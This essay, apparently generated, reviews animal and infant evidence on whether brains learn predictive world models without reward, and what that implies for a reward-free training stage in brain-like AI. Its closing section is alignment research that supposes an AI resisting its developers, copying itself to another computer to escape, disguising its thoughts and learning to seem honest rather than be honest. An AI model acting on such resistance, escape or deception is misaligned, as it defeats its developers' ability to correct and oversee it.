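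Latent learning is therefore good evidence that rats can learn a layout without a food reward. It's weaker evidence that they can learn without any reward, because a rat that explores is presumably seeking something, even if only novelty. In that respect the rats resemble Plan2Explore, which is trained with a curiosity reward.

Tolman later made the stronger claim that rats have a cognitive map, which should let them take shortcuts they have never used. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, finds that his best-known shortcut experiment replicates poorly. This doesn't undermine latent learning, since a rat that knows which turn leads where can improve after one meal even without an overall map.

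### Linking two cues before either predicts reward

Sensory preconditioning gives a rat much less choice over what it experiences than a maze does, because the experimenter presents the cues. The rat repeatedly hears a tone and then sees a light, and nothing else happens. Later, the light comes on just before food arrives, until the rat goes to the food cup when it sees the light. The experimenter then plays the tone alone. If the rat goes to the cup, it must have connected the tone with the food through the light, because the tone never came before food. Other rats hear the tone and see the light at unrelated times, to check that the response isn't just a reaction to any familiar sound.

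*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a new cue because the experimenter pairs it with one that already predicts something like food. If the new cue is a tone and the established one is a light, the light is already valuable when the experimenter pairs them, so the tone could acquire value directly. In sensory preconditioning, the rat links the two cues before either has such value.

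Psychologists disagree about when the rat connects the tone to the food. It may reason forward during the test, from the tone to the light to the food. Or the light may have reminded it of the tone while it was learning about the food, so that the tone became valuable then. In both explanations, the rat had already learned the link between the tone and the light, a very small piece of a world model, before there was any food. However, experiments on dopamine have complicated the idea that the brain's reward signals play no part in such learning.

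### Mice in virtual corridors

Behaviour alone can't show what changes in the cortex during unrewarded experience. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded activity in the visual cortex of mice that learned a task and of mice that saw the same images without a task. Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, facing screens that showed two virtual corridors in random order. The walls had photographic textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. In the task, thirsty mice could then get a drop of water, but only in the leaf corridor. After about two weeks, these mice licked in the leaf corridor in anticipation of the water.

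Other mice ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but they received no water there and weren't thirsty. A control group ran through corridors with striped gratings on the walls, to test whether virtual reality itself changed the cortex.

Each recording captured between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once, in the primary visual cortex and the higher visual areas around it. Zhong and colleagues measured how well each neuron distinguished the two corridors:

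d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron that averages 10 in the leaf corridor and 7 in the circle corridor, with standard deviations of 8 and 12, has a d′ of 0.3, which is just enough to count as selective.

After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which are nearest the midline of the brain. The increase was similar in mice that received water and mice that didn't, but with four mice in the first group and nine in the second, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The increase didn't occur in mice that had seen only gratings.

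Zhong and colleagues also tested a finer distinction. They added a second leaf corridor, which never had water and whose texture came from a different part of the same photograph. The thirsty mice licked there at first and then learned not to. In mice with no experience of the corridors, the two leaf textures produced similar patterns of activity. Training made the patterns more distinct, especially in the medial areas. The patterns also became more distinct in mice that never received water in either corridor, so this change did not require one texture to predict water.

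The mice seem to have learned about the images rather than about positions in a corridor. Neurons fired in unrelated orders in the two leaf corridors, yet both corridors could be identified as leafy from the neurons' combined activity. This was true even before training, so the cortex didn't have to learn the general category of leaves during the experiment.

Water did make a difference in the anterior visual areas. In the rewarded mice only, Zhong and colleagues found neurons there that became active in the leaf corridor and fell quiet when the water arrived. They identified these neurons by comparing trials with early and late water, because a neuron that signals expected water should stay active longer when the water is late. The activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped when licking increased, so it wasn't simply a by-product of licking. In the second leaf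 corridor, the activity was higher on trials when the mouse licked, and it faded once the mice learned there was no water.

The medial areas changed in similar ways with or without water, while the anterior areas learned to signal expected water. This looks a little like a Dreamer agent with its reward errors blocked.

#### Faster learning after unrewarded experience

Zhong and colleagues used 23 new mice to test whether the changes in the cortex helped with learning the task later. Eleven spent 10 days running through textured corridors without water, seven did the same with gratings, and five had no pretraining in virtual corridors. All 23 then trained for five days with water in the second half of one corridor. On the first day the water arrived automatically, and after that the mice had to lick for it.

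The mice that had seen only gratings or had no pretraining didn't learn to distinguish the corridors on the first day that they had to lick. The mice pretrained on textures generally learned much faster, and one stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about 10 trials. By the fifth day, all three groups distinguished the corridors well.

The unrewarded experience therefore made learning faster but gave no clear advantage in the end. The grating group shows that practice at running in virtual reality wasn't enough to speed up learning. However, each mouse in the textured group pretrained on the same two textures it later had to distinguish, so the experiment doesn't show whether experience with leaves and circles would help a mouse distinguish rocks from bricks. A language model's pretraining, by contrast, prepares it for tasks that nobody had in mind.

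#### What "unrewarded" means here

The unrewarded mice received no water in the corridors, but they may have enjoyed running. Zhong and colleagues replaced the running wheels in the home cages with tubes, hoping the mice would run longer during the experiment. The corridor also moved only while the mouse ran, so a mouse that liked new scenery had a reason to keep running.

This is less of a problem than it was for the exploring rats. The corridors came in random order and moved at a fixed speed, so a mouse could decide whether to see more but not what it saw next. Enjoyment of running also wouldn't make leaves more rewarding than circles. Still, the cortex may learn only when the animal is alert and interested, and the brain's reward systems may help keep it that way.

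The mice were also between 2 and 11 months old, and their brains had developed during ordinary lives with many rewards. Zhong and colleagues saw no difference in the results of two mice raised in complete darkness, but those two had still fed and explored. The experiment shows that a mature visual cortex can keep learning without a task reward, which is better evidence for separate losses in the medial areas than for a separate stage at the start of life.

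Even the evidence for separate losses is limited. The medial areas changed without a water reward, but reward might still influence them when it is available. The visual cortex is also only part of the cortex, and its anterior areas behaved differently from its medial ones. Frontal areas that help to choose actions may depend much more on reward.

Zhong and colleagues did not directly test prediction. Neurons that distinguish leaves from circles would be useful in a world model's encoder, but they need not predict anything. The paper does cite other work in which neurons in mouse visual cortex responded in anticipation of the next image in a learned sequence. Some researchers interpret this as evidence that the brain learns to predict without reward.

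### Learning without reward at a single connection

For the cortex to learn in this way, the connections between its neurons must be able to change usefully without a reward signal. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, propose a rule that uses only information available at the connection and the receiving neuron:

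dW/dt = η x f′(a) [−dz/dt + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄)]

W is the strength of the connection, x is the activity arriving through it, and z is the activity of the receiving neuron, with recent average z̄ and variance σ². The constant η sets the speed of learning, and λ sets the balance between the two terms in the brackets. f′(a) is how strongly the neuron responds to a small change in its total input a.

The −dz/dt term pushes the neuron's activity to stay steady, so that its present activity predicts its future activity. A neuron that responds to dogs can satisfy this term, because it stays active as a dog runs past even though the light on the retina keeps changing. A neuron that never responds could also satisfy it, which is representation collapse again. The other term prevents this by pushing activity away from its average, much as the variance term does in a JEPA. This other term is a form of Hebbian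 learning, in which connections strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together.

Halvagal and Zenke trained an artificial network with this rule, plus a term that discourages neurons in the same layer from duplicating one another. A simple classifier identified objects in photographs with 63.2% accuracy from the network's output, compared with 31.6% from the raw pixels. Without the predictive term, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Halvagal and Zenke made each training sequence by altering one photograph in different ways, rather than using real video. Their result shows that a simple local rule can learn useful features without labels or reward, but not that the cortex uses this rule. That idea has some support, because the model also reproduces changes that experimenters recorded in monkeys' visual cortex after altering what the monkeys saw.

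A brain would also need some way to use such features once a reward arrives. Legenstein, Wilbert and Wiskott (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams*, demonstrated one with a simulated fish that had to find an invisible target in a pool. The only input was an overhead picture of 155 by 155 pixels, or 24,025 numbers. While the fish drifted around at random, a network learned to reduce each picture to 64 features or fewer. Each feature y had to change as slowly as possible, which means minimising:

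slowness loss = the average of (dy/dt)²

To prevent collapse, each feature had to have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with the others. As the fish swims past, a single pixel switches abruptly between dark and light, but the fish's position changes smoothly. Features that vary slowly therefore tend to carry information about position.

A small second network then learned from reward to steer the fish, using only the slow features as input. It learned about as fast as a network that received an informative summary of the situation directly, and about as fast as rats in a similar task. The two networks had separate losses, training stages and data, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent.

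The early stage depended partly on the task, because Legenstein and colleagues trained a new feature network for each of their two tasks, on scenes containing the objects used in that task. They write that the division between learning features and learning from reward is "most likely not so strict in the brain". For example, they suggest that acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts activity in sensory areas, could help select features that suit the current task.

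### Infants as pretrained models

In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) propose that the human brain starts life with a stage devoted to prediction, a possibility that experiments on adult animals can't test. A foundation model is a large network that learns from a great deal of unlabelled data and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. A horse can walk on the day it is born, while a human takes about a year. Cusack and colleagues suggest that the infant spends much of this time learning representations that later help it learn more quickly to walk and talk.

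Cusack and colleagues cite a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal. The events follow a similar order in every species, and humans are born relatively late in the sequence compared with many others. This is evidence against the usual view that human babies are born early, with immature brains, because a larger head wouldn't fit through the mother's pelvis or because the mother can't supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy. Brain scans also show that the main connections in a newborn's brain resemble an adult's. By 2 to 9 months, parts of the visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places and bodies.

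Infants know very few words before about 8 months, so they can't learn object categories from labels, and at that age they can perform few actions that reinforcement learning could improve. But they see many objects. Cusack and colleagues estimate that an infant sees a new one every 10 seconds for 10 waking hours, or 3,600 a day. They also cite simulated bodies that adapt more easily to many different movements if they first learn only by watching and then train with rewards.

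This indirect evidence shows that infants' brains are developed enough to learn from their senses, and that learning this way works well in machines, but not that infants follow the same sequence. It also does not settle why humans are helpless for so long. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that slow motor development might instead reflect the difficulty of walking on two legs. Macaques are another problem, because they have a shorter helpless period but seem to develop quite similar visual representations.

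Cusack and colleagues make predictions that could settle some of this. If the early stage is self-supervised, patterns of activity in an infant's brain should at first resemble those in self-supervised networks and only later those in networks trained with labels. Other brain systems, such as the frontal lobes for choosing actions, should join in after the helpless period. Evidence on the frontal lobes already complicates this second prediction, because Cusack and colleagues cite a study in which visual attention engaged the prefrontal cortex early in the first year. Attention needn't involve learning a policy, but it does affect where an infant looks, and so what the infant learns from.

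Infants also get plenty of reward, including milk, warmth and company every day, and they can look, suck and cry long before they can crawl. Cusack and colleagues accept that social rewards from caregivers probably contribute, and that infants direct their own learning through curiosity. But because infants are helpless, these rewards can only partly shape what they experience. Other people decide where they go and what is in front of them. Infants are a little like V-JEPA 2 in this way, since it learned from video that other people had chosen to film.

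Some learning may begin before an animal's eyes open. A mouse opens its eyes about two weeks after birth, and before then waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. These waves help organise the connections between the eyes and the brain. Neighbouring cells fire together as a wave passes, so a Hebbian rule can sort their connections into an orderly map of the visual field. The mouse doesn't choose the waves or get any reward for them, which makes them a better example of separate data than anything in the maze and corridor experiments. But the retina generates them without input from the outside world, so the mouse can't learn from them how objects behave or what will happen when it acts.

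## Evidence that reward shapes what the cortex learns to predict

A mouse that gets no water in a virtual corridor still has a working reward system. Cells in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, release dopamine across much of the cortex, and many of them fire when a reward is better than the animal expected. If the cortex needs this signal to learn, switching off reward in a cortex-like machine could impair learning far more than withholding water from a mouse does.

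Reward might change how strongly the cortex learns from an event, or become one of the things the cortex predicts. The reward system might also supply the error signal the cortex learns from, or determine what the animal experiences.

### How strongly the cortex learns

Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001), in *Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, played a 9-kHz tone to seven rats and passed a small current through the ventral tegmental area half a second to a second later. They repeated this for two hours a day over 20 days, for a total of about 7,000 pairings. The rats would press a bar to get the same current, so it was rewarding.

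Cells tuned to frequencies near 9 kHz took up 23.4% of the primary auditory cortex in untrained rats and 33.4% in trained rats. This area as a whole hadn't grown, and the regions for neighbouring frequencies had shrunk. A second auditory area, which barely responds to tones in untrained rats, became tuned almost exclusively to 9 kHz.

The maps didn't change detectably in four rats that heard the tone without the current, in two that got the current without the tone, or in three that got both after drugs had blocked their dopamine receptors. The change also depended on timing. In three more rats, a 4-kHz tone came half a second before the current and a 9-kHz tone half a second after it. The region for 4 kHz, the tone that predicted the reward, expanded, and the region for 9 kHz shrank.

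An engineer could get a similar effect by giving some prediction errors more weight. In the ball game, leaving out the ball added 4 to the total squared error, and leaving out the leaves added about 10. Multiplying the ball's error by 3 would raise it to 12, so a model with room for only one of them would encode the ball. The model would still learn only from prediction errors, but reward would affect how much each error counts.

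The tone alone changed nothing, which is puzzling because Zhong and colleagues' mice developed new selectivity without water. Four rats are a small sample, and a repeated tone gives the cortex much less to learn than a corridor of photographs. The two experiments also measured different things, since a map can keep its proportions while its cells become more selective. Together they suggest that reward can redirect learning in sensory cortex, but not that sensory cortex needs reward to learn.

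The current was also an unnatural signal. It excited whatever lay near the electrode and kept the same strength for 20 days, whereas a dopamine cell normally responds less to a reward as the animal comes to expect it. But the effect extends beyond rats and sounds. Arsenault and Vanduffel (2019), in *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates*, paired such stimulation with an image that was irrelevant to the macaques' task, and activity in response to the image increased. It is less clear how the signal reaches sensory cortex; *Optogenetic stimulation of the VTA modulates a frequency-specific gain of thalamocortical inputs* (2019) describes the connections from the ventral tegmental area as still rather elusive.

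#### Dopamine in motor cortex

In *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity* (2009), Molina-Luna, Pekanovic and colleagues trained rats to reach for food pellets with one paw. Before training, they used a toxin in six of the rats to destroy the dopamine fibres in the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw. These rats learned significantly worse than 11 rats with sham injections. In ten other rats, the researchers destroyed the fibres after the rats had learned to reach, and this didn't affect their performance.

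A possible reason is that dopamine helps strengthen the connections between cells in the motor cortex. In slices of motor cortex, repeated electrical stimulation strengthened these connections by 43% in normal conditions, but by only 11% or 12% when a drug blocked either of the two main types of dopamine receptor.

Molina-Luna and colleagues then gave some of the damaged rats levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, through a pump. These rats caught up with the controls in three or four days, while damaged rats without levodopa didn't improve, although the difference between the damaged rats with and without levodopa was not statistically significant. The pump ran continuously, whether or not the rat had just won a pellet. This suggests that the motor cortex mainly needs enough dopamine to be present, and can do without a precisely timed signal for each reward. Surviving fibres might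 still have released some of the extra dopamine at the right moments, though.

Some learning still occurred without the fibres. In *Refinement of learned skilled movement representation in motor cortex deep output layer* (2017), control rats were significantly quicker at their first successful reach by day 3, while dopamine-depleted rats took until day 5. The dopamine-depleted rats also lost much of each day's progress overnight.

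A rat that practises reaching is learning what to do as well as what will happen, so these experiments may be better evidence about learning a policy than about learning a world model. Recordings of dopamine don't resolve this. Gorkowska-Nosal, Drwiega and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dopamine-sensitive motor cortical circuits in the development and execution*, measured dopamine in the motor cortex of 27 mice that moved a joystick to get water. Dopamine rose with the movement, more so when the movement was faster, and rose again when the water came. When the researchers lengthened the delay before the water from one second to three, the signal faded at the usual time and rose once the water arrived.

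The cells that send this dopamine may be specialised. According to *Motor skill learning and reward consumption differentially affect VTA activation* (2018), the ventral tegmental cells that project to motor cortex don't also project to the prefrontal cortex or to the nucleus accumbens, a region often studied in reward research. Dopamine could therefore signal different things in different parts of the brain.

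### When the cortex predicts the reward itself

In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear found signs of reward in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They fitted rats with goggles that flashed a light in one eye as the rat approached a water tube. Scientific American's *Selective Vision* explains that the rat needed half as many licks to get water after a flash in the left eye as after a flash in the right.

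At first the cells responded only to the light. MIT News reported that after training, many of them stayed active from the flash until the water came. Others reduced their activity until the water was expected, or peaked around that time. The review *Timing as an intrinsic property of neural networks* notes that some peaks came more than a second after the flash ended, even when there was no water. The responses were specific to one eye, and their timing matched that eye's delay between flash and water.

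Reward may not have a special role here, because water on the tongue is also an observation. A world model that predicts everything the robot senses will predict a full battery or a plate in the rack, whether or not anyone rewards them. If the visual cortex were only predicting observations, it should time neutral events just as well as rewarded ones. *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes Evoke Persistent but Not Interval Timing Activity in V1* (2021) found that cues for a neutral outcome kept the cells active, but the activity didn't track the delay. Training with an unpleasant outcome suppressed the activity. So the value of the outcome seems to affect what the visual cortex learns to predict, although animals may also pay less attention to neutral events.

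Acetylcholine, rather than dopamine, may signal the reward here. *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits in the visual cortex* (2018) reports that rats need acetylcholine from the basal forebrain, a group of structures beneath the cortex, to learn the reward's timing but not to express it afterwards. Experimenters also trained slices of visual cortex in a dish by stimulating each slice electrically and then, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds later, releasing a puff of a drug that mimics acetylcholine. After training, a single electrical pulse produced activity whose duration was proportional to the delay. A slice receives no visual input or reward, so the local circuit can evidently learn an interval if a chemical marks its end.

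It isn't clear how far this explains other effects of reward on vision. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* (2026) found that reward was associated with reduced activity in a middle layer of the cortex. The experiment didn't measure acetylcholine, so the paper treats its role as a testable hypothesis. Reward can also act less selectively. *Learning enhances encoding of time and temporal surprise in mouse primary sensory cortex* (2022) cites evidence that rewards unconnected with any image are enough to strengthen responses in the visual cortex.

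### Dopamine and links between neutral events

The most direct challenge to separate losses comes from experiments in which dopamine cells affect learning about events that have no reward attached. In the standard theory, dopamine reports an error in predicted value:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If a tone precedes a light and neither is related to food, every term is zero. Dopamine should then carry no information about the link between them, which is what an animal learns in the first stage of sensory preconditioning.

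Sharpe, Chang and colleagues tested this in 2017, in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*. Their rats first learned that cue A comes before cue X. Next, the researchers presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Rats normally learn little about C, an effect called blocking, because A already predicts X and there is no error left to learn from. The researchers used light to activate dopamine cells for a second as X began, creating an artificial error. They then paired X with food.

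In the final test, the rats went to the food port more when C was presented alone than they did for a control cue that had the same training without the well-timed stimulation. C had never come before food, so the rats must have connected it with food through X. Their response to C also fell after the food had been paired with illness, which suggests that C brought that particular food to mind and hadn't simply become attractive. In another experiment, suppressing the dopamine cells during ordinary preconditioning weakened the link between the two neutral cues.

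The cortex is involved in learning links between neutral cues. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) suppressed the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. The rats later failed to connect the first cue with food.

#### A prediction error for everything

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed an explanation in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error* (2018). They suggest that dopamine reports errors in predicting many features of the world, of which reward is only one. For each feature j, the animal learns Mⱼ, the discounted amount of that feature it can expect in future, and the error is:

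δⱼ = φⱼ(sₜ) + γMⱼ(sₜ₊₁) − Mⱼ(sₜ)

Here φⱼ(sₜ) measures how much of feature j is present now. The equation is the standard one with "reward" replaced by "feature j", and M is a successor representation like the one in Menezes and colleagues' simulated maze.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a tone comes just before a light with a light feature of 1. At first, the animal expects no light after the tone, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Once it has learned to expect the light, M is 0.9 and the error is zero. If a second cue is added at this point, the animal has no error from which to learn about it, and this failure to learn is called blocking. If an experimenter now activates the dopamine cells, the false error makes the animal learn about the second cue anyway.

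Other experiments fit the theory. Takahashi and colleagues (2017) gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally, and dopamine cells fired when the flavour unexpectedly changed. But the cortex can't learn from a single number which of its predictions were wrong. If chocolate appears in place of vanilla, the errors are +1 and −1, and their sum is zero. The theory therefore works only if different cells respond to different features, or if cells respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones. Stalnaker and colleagues (2019) found some support for the first possibility, because they could identify the unexpected flavour from the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine cells.

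Researchers still disagree about whether the cells teach a link or simply make a cue valuable. Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) paired neutral cues with activation of dopamine cells and no other reward. The cues came to trigger movement, and rats would work for some of them, as if the cues had become valuable in themselves. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) may have found part of the reason. Activating the cells 20 times a second, close to a natural prediction error, didn't give cues value, and rats would work for it only when every response was rewarded. At 50 times a second, rats worked hard for the stimulation and treated it as a particular reward. An experiment can therefore find either result depending on how hard it drives the cells. (Bao and colleagues used bursts at 100 times a second.)

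Dopamine matters both when a young songbird memorises an older tutor's song, which looks like a stage of prediction without reward, and when it then practises thousands of times. During practice, the dopamine signal depends on learned predictions, because the cells fire according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song than expected, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk describes. Tanaka and colleagues (2018) studied the listening stage in young zebra finches. They found that dopamine reached a song area of the brain when a live tutor sang, and that birds in which they blocked the signal copied the song poorly.

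If Gardner and colleagues are right, experiments that disable dopamine can't show that the cortex needs reward, because they also disable an error signal that would exist even without reward. Sharpe's results are hard to explain if the standard theory is right. Either way, the brain's anatomy doesn't separate reward errors from other errors as neatly as a stop-gradient does.

### Who chooses the experience

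Even if the cortex learned only from sensory errors, what it learned would depend on where the animal went and what it looked at. Richard Held and Alan Hein published a famous demonstration with kittens in 1963. They raised most of the kittens in darkness, then gave ten pairs visual experience in a carousel with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and a system of bars and gears moved the other, which sat in a small gondola, along the same path. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten in the harness controlled the movement.

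Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials. The passive kittens chose more or less at random, but they behaved normally after two days of moving freely in the light.

This is evidence of learning from one's own actions rather than from reward, since a kitten that walked at random would also learn how the view changes when it steps forward. Attention may have mattered as well as movement, because the kitten carried in the gondola had little reason to watch the stripes. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that confined kittens could learn to avoid the deep side if they had watched moving toys that held their interest.

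Human infants can choose where to look before they can walk. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes cites evidence that the newborn brainstem forces attention onto faces and speech. He suspects that brain-like AGI would need something similar, because curiosity alone wouldn't steer it toward any particular subject. An AI driven only to find patterns might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people, or endlessly run a simple mathematical program internally.

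Surprise also affects what infants learn and how they explore. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw a ball roll down a ramp and apparently pass through a solid wall, while others saw the wall stop it. Infants who had seen the impossible event then learned that the ball made a certain sound, while the others showed no sign of learning it. When the infants could play with the toys, they tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and drop one that had seemed to float.

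A small innate bias can have large effects on later learning. The model in Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), also described in *Asterisk*, starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. It treats whatever causes the movement as a likely hand, then learns to tell where a person is looking by using the assumption that people tend to look at hands. The model learns this without reward, but its designers decided in advance what it should attend to.

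### Thoughts as training data

Byrnes thinks that motivation selects an animal's thoughts as well as its surroundings. In his account, the cortex continually generates thoughts, including memories, plans and ideas about what might happen next. Other circuits, which he calls thought assessors, learn to predict how the hypothalamus and brainstem will respond to a thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors, for responses such as crying or goosebumps, and one of them estimates valence. If a thought has high valence, the brain keeps it, develops it and carries out any action it includes. If the valence is low, the brain drops the thought and the cortex generates another.

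Suppose a woman receives a letter from the tax office. The thought of opening it is unpleasant, so her mind soon turns to where to have dinner, which she enjoys thinking about for ten minutes. After a year of this, she can predict a great deal about local restaurants but very little about tax. Her cortex may have learned only from prediction errors, but valence determined which predictions it made.

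Thinking can also improve a world model without new information from outside. In Byrnes's example, a learner believes that demand falls when prices rise, and that many studies find minimum wages don't cause unemployment. If it keeps both ideas in mind long enough, it may work out a more sophisticated view that reconciles them. A learner that found the contradiction boring would stop thinking about it and keep both crude beliefs.

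This account is compatible with separate losses. Byrnes expects only part of the learned network to receive the main reward signal, so reward need not directly adjust the cells that predict what an animal will see. Keeping the data separate is much harder, because valence filters the thoughts the model learns from, even in an empty room. The evidence for this account is less direct than the evidence for dopamine's effects. *Asterisk*, which is sympathetic to the account, calls it far from validated in its details.

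#### Doya's division of labour

Kenji Doya had proposed a cleaner separation in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999). He argued that the three structures differ mainly in how they learn, whatever the task. The cerebellum learns by supervision, using signals from a region of the brainstem that indicate how large its errors are. The basal ganglia learn by reinforcement, using dopamine. The cortex learns without supervision, from the statistics of its input.

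If Doya is right, different parts of the brain do handle prediction and reward, but the cortex is only part of the world model. In his scheme, the cortex learns a compact description of the situation, and the cerebellum learns models of what an action will do. An engineer who copied only the cortex might end up with an encoder and no predictor, roughly like V-JEPA 2 before its second stage.

The dopamine experiments rule out a strict version of this division, in which reward signals never affect cortical learning. In a review the following year, Doya allowed that signals such as dopamine may regulate unsupervised learning in the cortex. His scheme is also compatible with Byrnes's, because the cortex could apply an unsupervised rule, as Doya proposes, to thoughts that valence has selected, as Byrnes proposes.

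### When the learning rule itself needs reward

Whether a reward-free stage is possible at all depends on the rule by which connections change. Miconi (2017), in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics observed during*, cognitive tasks, uses a rule in which reward is indispensable:

ΔJ = ηe(R − R̄)

J is the strength of a connection and η sets the speed of learning. The trace e records how activity at the connection coincided with fluctuations in the receiving cell. R is the reward at the end of a trial, and R̄ is the expected reward. With this rule, a network of 200 model neurons learned to judge whether two successive signals were the same. It typically took 843 trials to reach 95 correct answers out of 100.

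Such a network would learn nothing if the reward slot were left empty, because R and R̄ would always be 0 and no connection would ever change. With a constant reward of 1, R̄ would soon reach 1 and learning would stop.

Other plausible rules don't mention reward. Stein Naves de Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, use:

Δw = η(xy² − hxy)

Here x is the incoming activity, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and h follows the recent average of y². The y² term strengthens connections that contribute to strong responses. The other term weakens connections and stops the neuron from following whichever inputs vary most. Given natural images, model neurons with a spiking version of this rule came to respond to edges at particular places and angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

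Neither model proves how the brain learns, and different areas may use different rules. Miconi compares his networks with recordings from frontal cortex during tasks, while Stein Naves de Brito and Gerstner model the development of the senses. This fits the mice in the corridors, whose medial visual areas changed with or without a water reward. If frontal cortex needs reward to learn, a reward-free stage might produce good vision but very little planning.

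### What each effect would mean for a reward-free stage

| How reward enters | Separation at risk | Likely effect of leaving reward out |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine changes how strongly the cortex learns | Losses | Slower learning, with less capacity for what matters to the goal |
| The cortex predicts the reward | Losses | An incomplete model, but one that a later reward predictor can extend |
| Dopamine carries errors about neutral events | Losses, if reward errors share the signal | Little, if the other errors can still reach the model |
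| Motivation chooses what the animal does and sees | Data, and stages if the motives must already be active | Gaps that other recordings may fill |
| Valence chooses which thoughts continue | Data and stages | Gaps that are much harder to fill |
| Every change in a connection depends on reward | Losses and stages | No learning at all |

An engineer needn't reproduce all of these effects. Dopamine serves several purposes in the cortex, but a programmer can give each purpose its own variable. Suppose a cortex-like algorithm changes its connections in proportion to dopamine × prediction error. Setting dopamine to 0 during the reward-free stage would prevent the model from learning, while fixing it at 1 would let the model learn from every error equally. The continuous supply of levodopa that helped Molina-Luna and colleagues' rats was a crude version of fixing dopamine at 1.

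However, the programmer would need to know what each signal does. Someone who copied the brain's wiring without understanding it might switch off reward and also lose the error signals needed to learn links between neutral cues. If they left everything connected, the supposedly reward-free system might learn to value some of its cues.

Other people's recordings can fill some of the gaps in a learner's experience of the outside world, but there is no comparable collection of thoughts. The closest is text, which records the thoughts people were motivated to write down. A cortex-like learner could instead continue its thoughts at random, but it would rarely complete a long, useful chain, just as random actions rarely open a locked cupboard.

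How much this matters depends on what the model has to cover. An infant probably doesn't need long chains of reasoning to learn that cups fall and faces turn, and the experiments on unrewarded animals suggest that a cortex can learn many such things without reward. Learning economics, or how to prove a theorem, seems to require returning repeatedly to difficult thoughts. If Byrnes is right about how brains do this, a brain-like AI would need some form of valence well before it understood such subjects.

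## What a reward-free stage would and would not do for safety

Even if a brain-like AI needs some form of valence to learn economics, it could spend its early training only predicting, and still learn a lot about cups, faces and everyday talk. Someone worried about safety might hope this period would let developers do three things: aim the AI's values at concepts it has already learned, examine its world model before it wants anything, and intervene after it understands what they are aiming at but before it can or would resist. The third matters most, because the developers would do both the aiming and the examining during that interval.

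### The interval before resistance

The plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* depends on a step Byrnes calls "bootstrapping", in which the AI has to understand human flourishing before it is both willing and able to resist. He suggests training the AI as if capability were the only aim, and hoping that it gains this understanding long before it resists.

Because resistance takes both willingness and ability, developers can lengthen the interval by delaying either one. Suppose the AI needs 100 days of training to understand flourishing and 60 days to become able to copy itself to another computer. If it learns from reward throughout and has its own goals by day 10, it is willing and able to resist from day 60, before it understands flourishing, so the developers have no interval. If they withhold reward until day 120, it understands flourishing for 20 days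 before it has any reason to resist. Confining the AI would also help, by delaying when it can escape.

A reward-free stage also spares the developers from having to detect when the interval ends. They have to make the edit before then, and the end will be hard to see if the AI has begun to disguise its thoughts. If the AI has no goals until the developers supply some, they decide when the interval ends. This assumes that prediction alone produces no goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) suggests that it might produce them, since a language model learns partly by mimicking people who have goals. A network that predicts camera images seems less likely to acquire goals, though it will need to represent those of the people it watches.

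Byrnes has always been unsure about the interval. In 2023 he accepted that developers might miss it, but he didn't think the problem was unsolvable. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he doubts a related hope, that an AI that wants approval would at first earn it honestly and only later learn to deceive, so developers could fix its motives in between. He thinks a predictive learner will find "coming across as honest" easier to learn than honesty, because a listener's immediate reaction depends on how the speaker comes across.

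The same difficulty could affect a purely predictive stage. Suppose an AI watches 100 conversations in which the speaker seems honest, but in five of them the speaker is lying. In all 100, the listener's next remark depends on how honest the speaker seems. Telling real honesty from apparent honesty improves the AI's predictions only when a lie comes to light before the recording ends, which might happen in one conversation. Developers who then search the model for a concept of honesty may find a concept of seeming honest instead. The AI would be more likely to learn the difference from longer recordings, or from histories and court cases in which the truth eventually comes out, which is a reason not to rush this stage.

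### If competence needs practice

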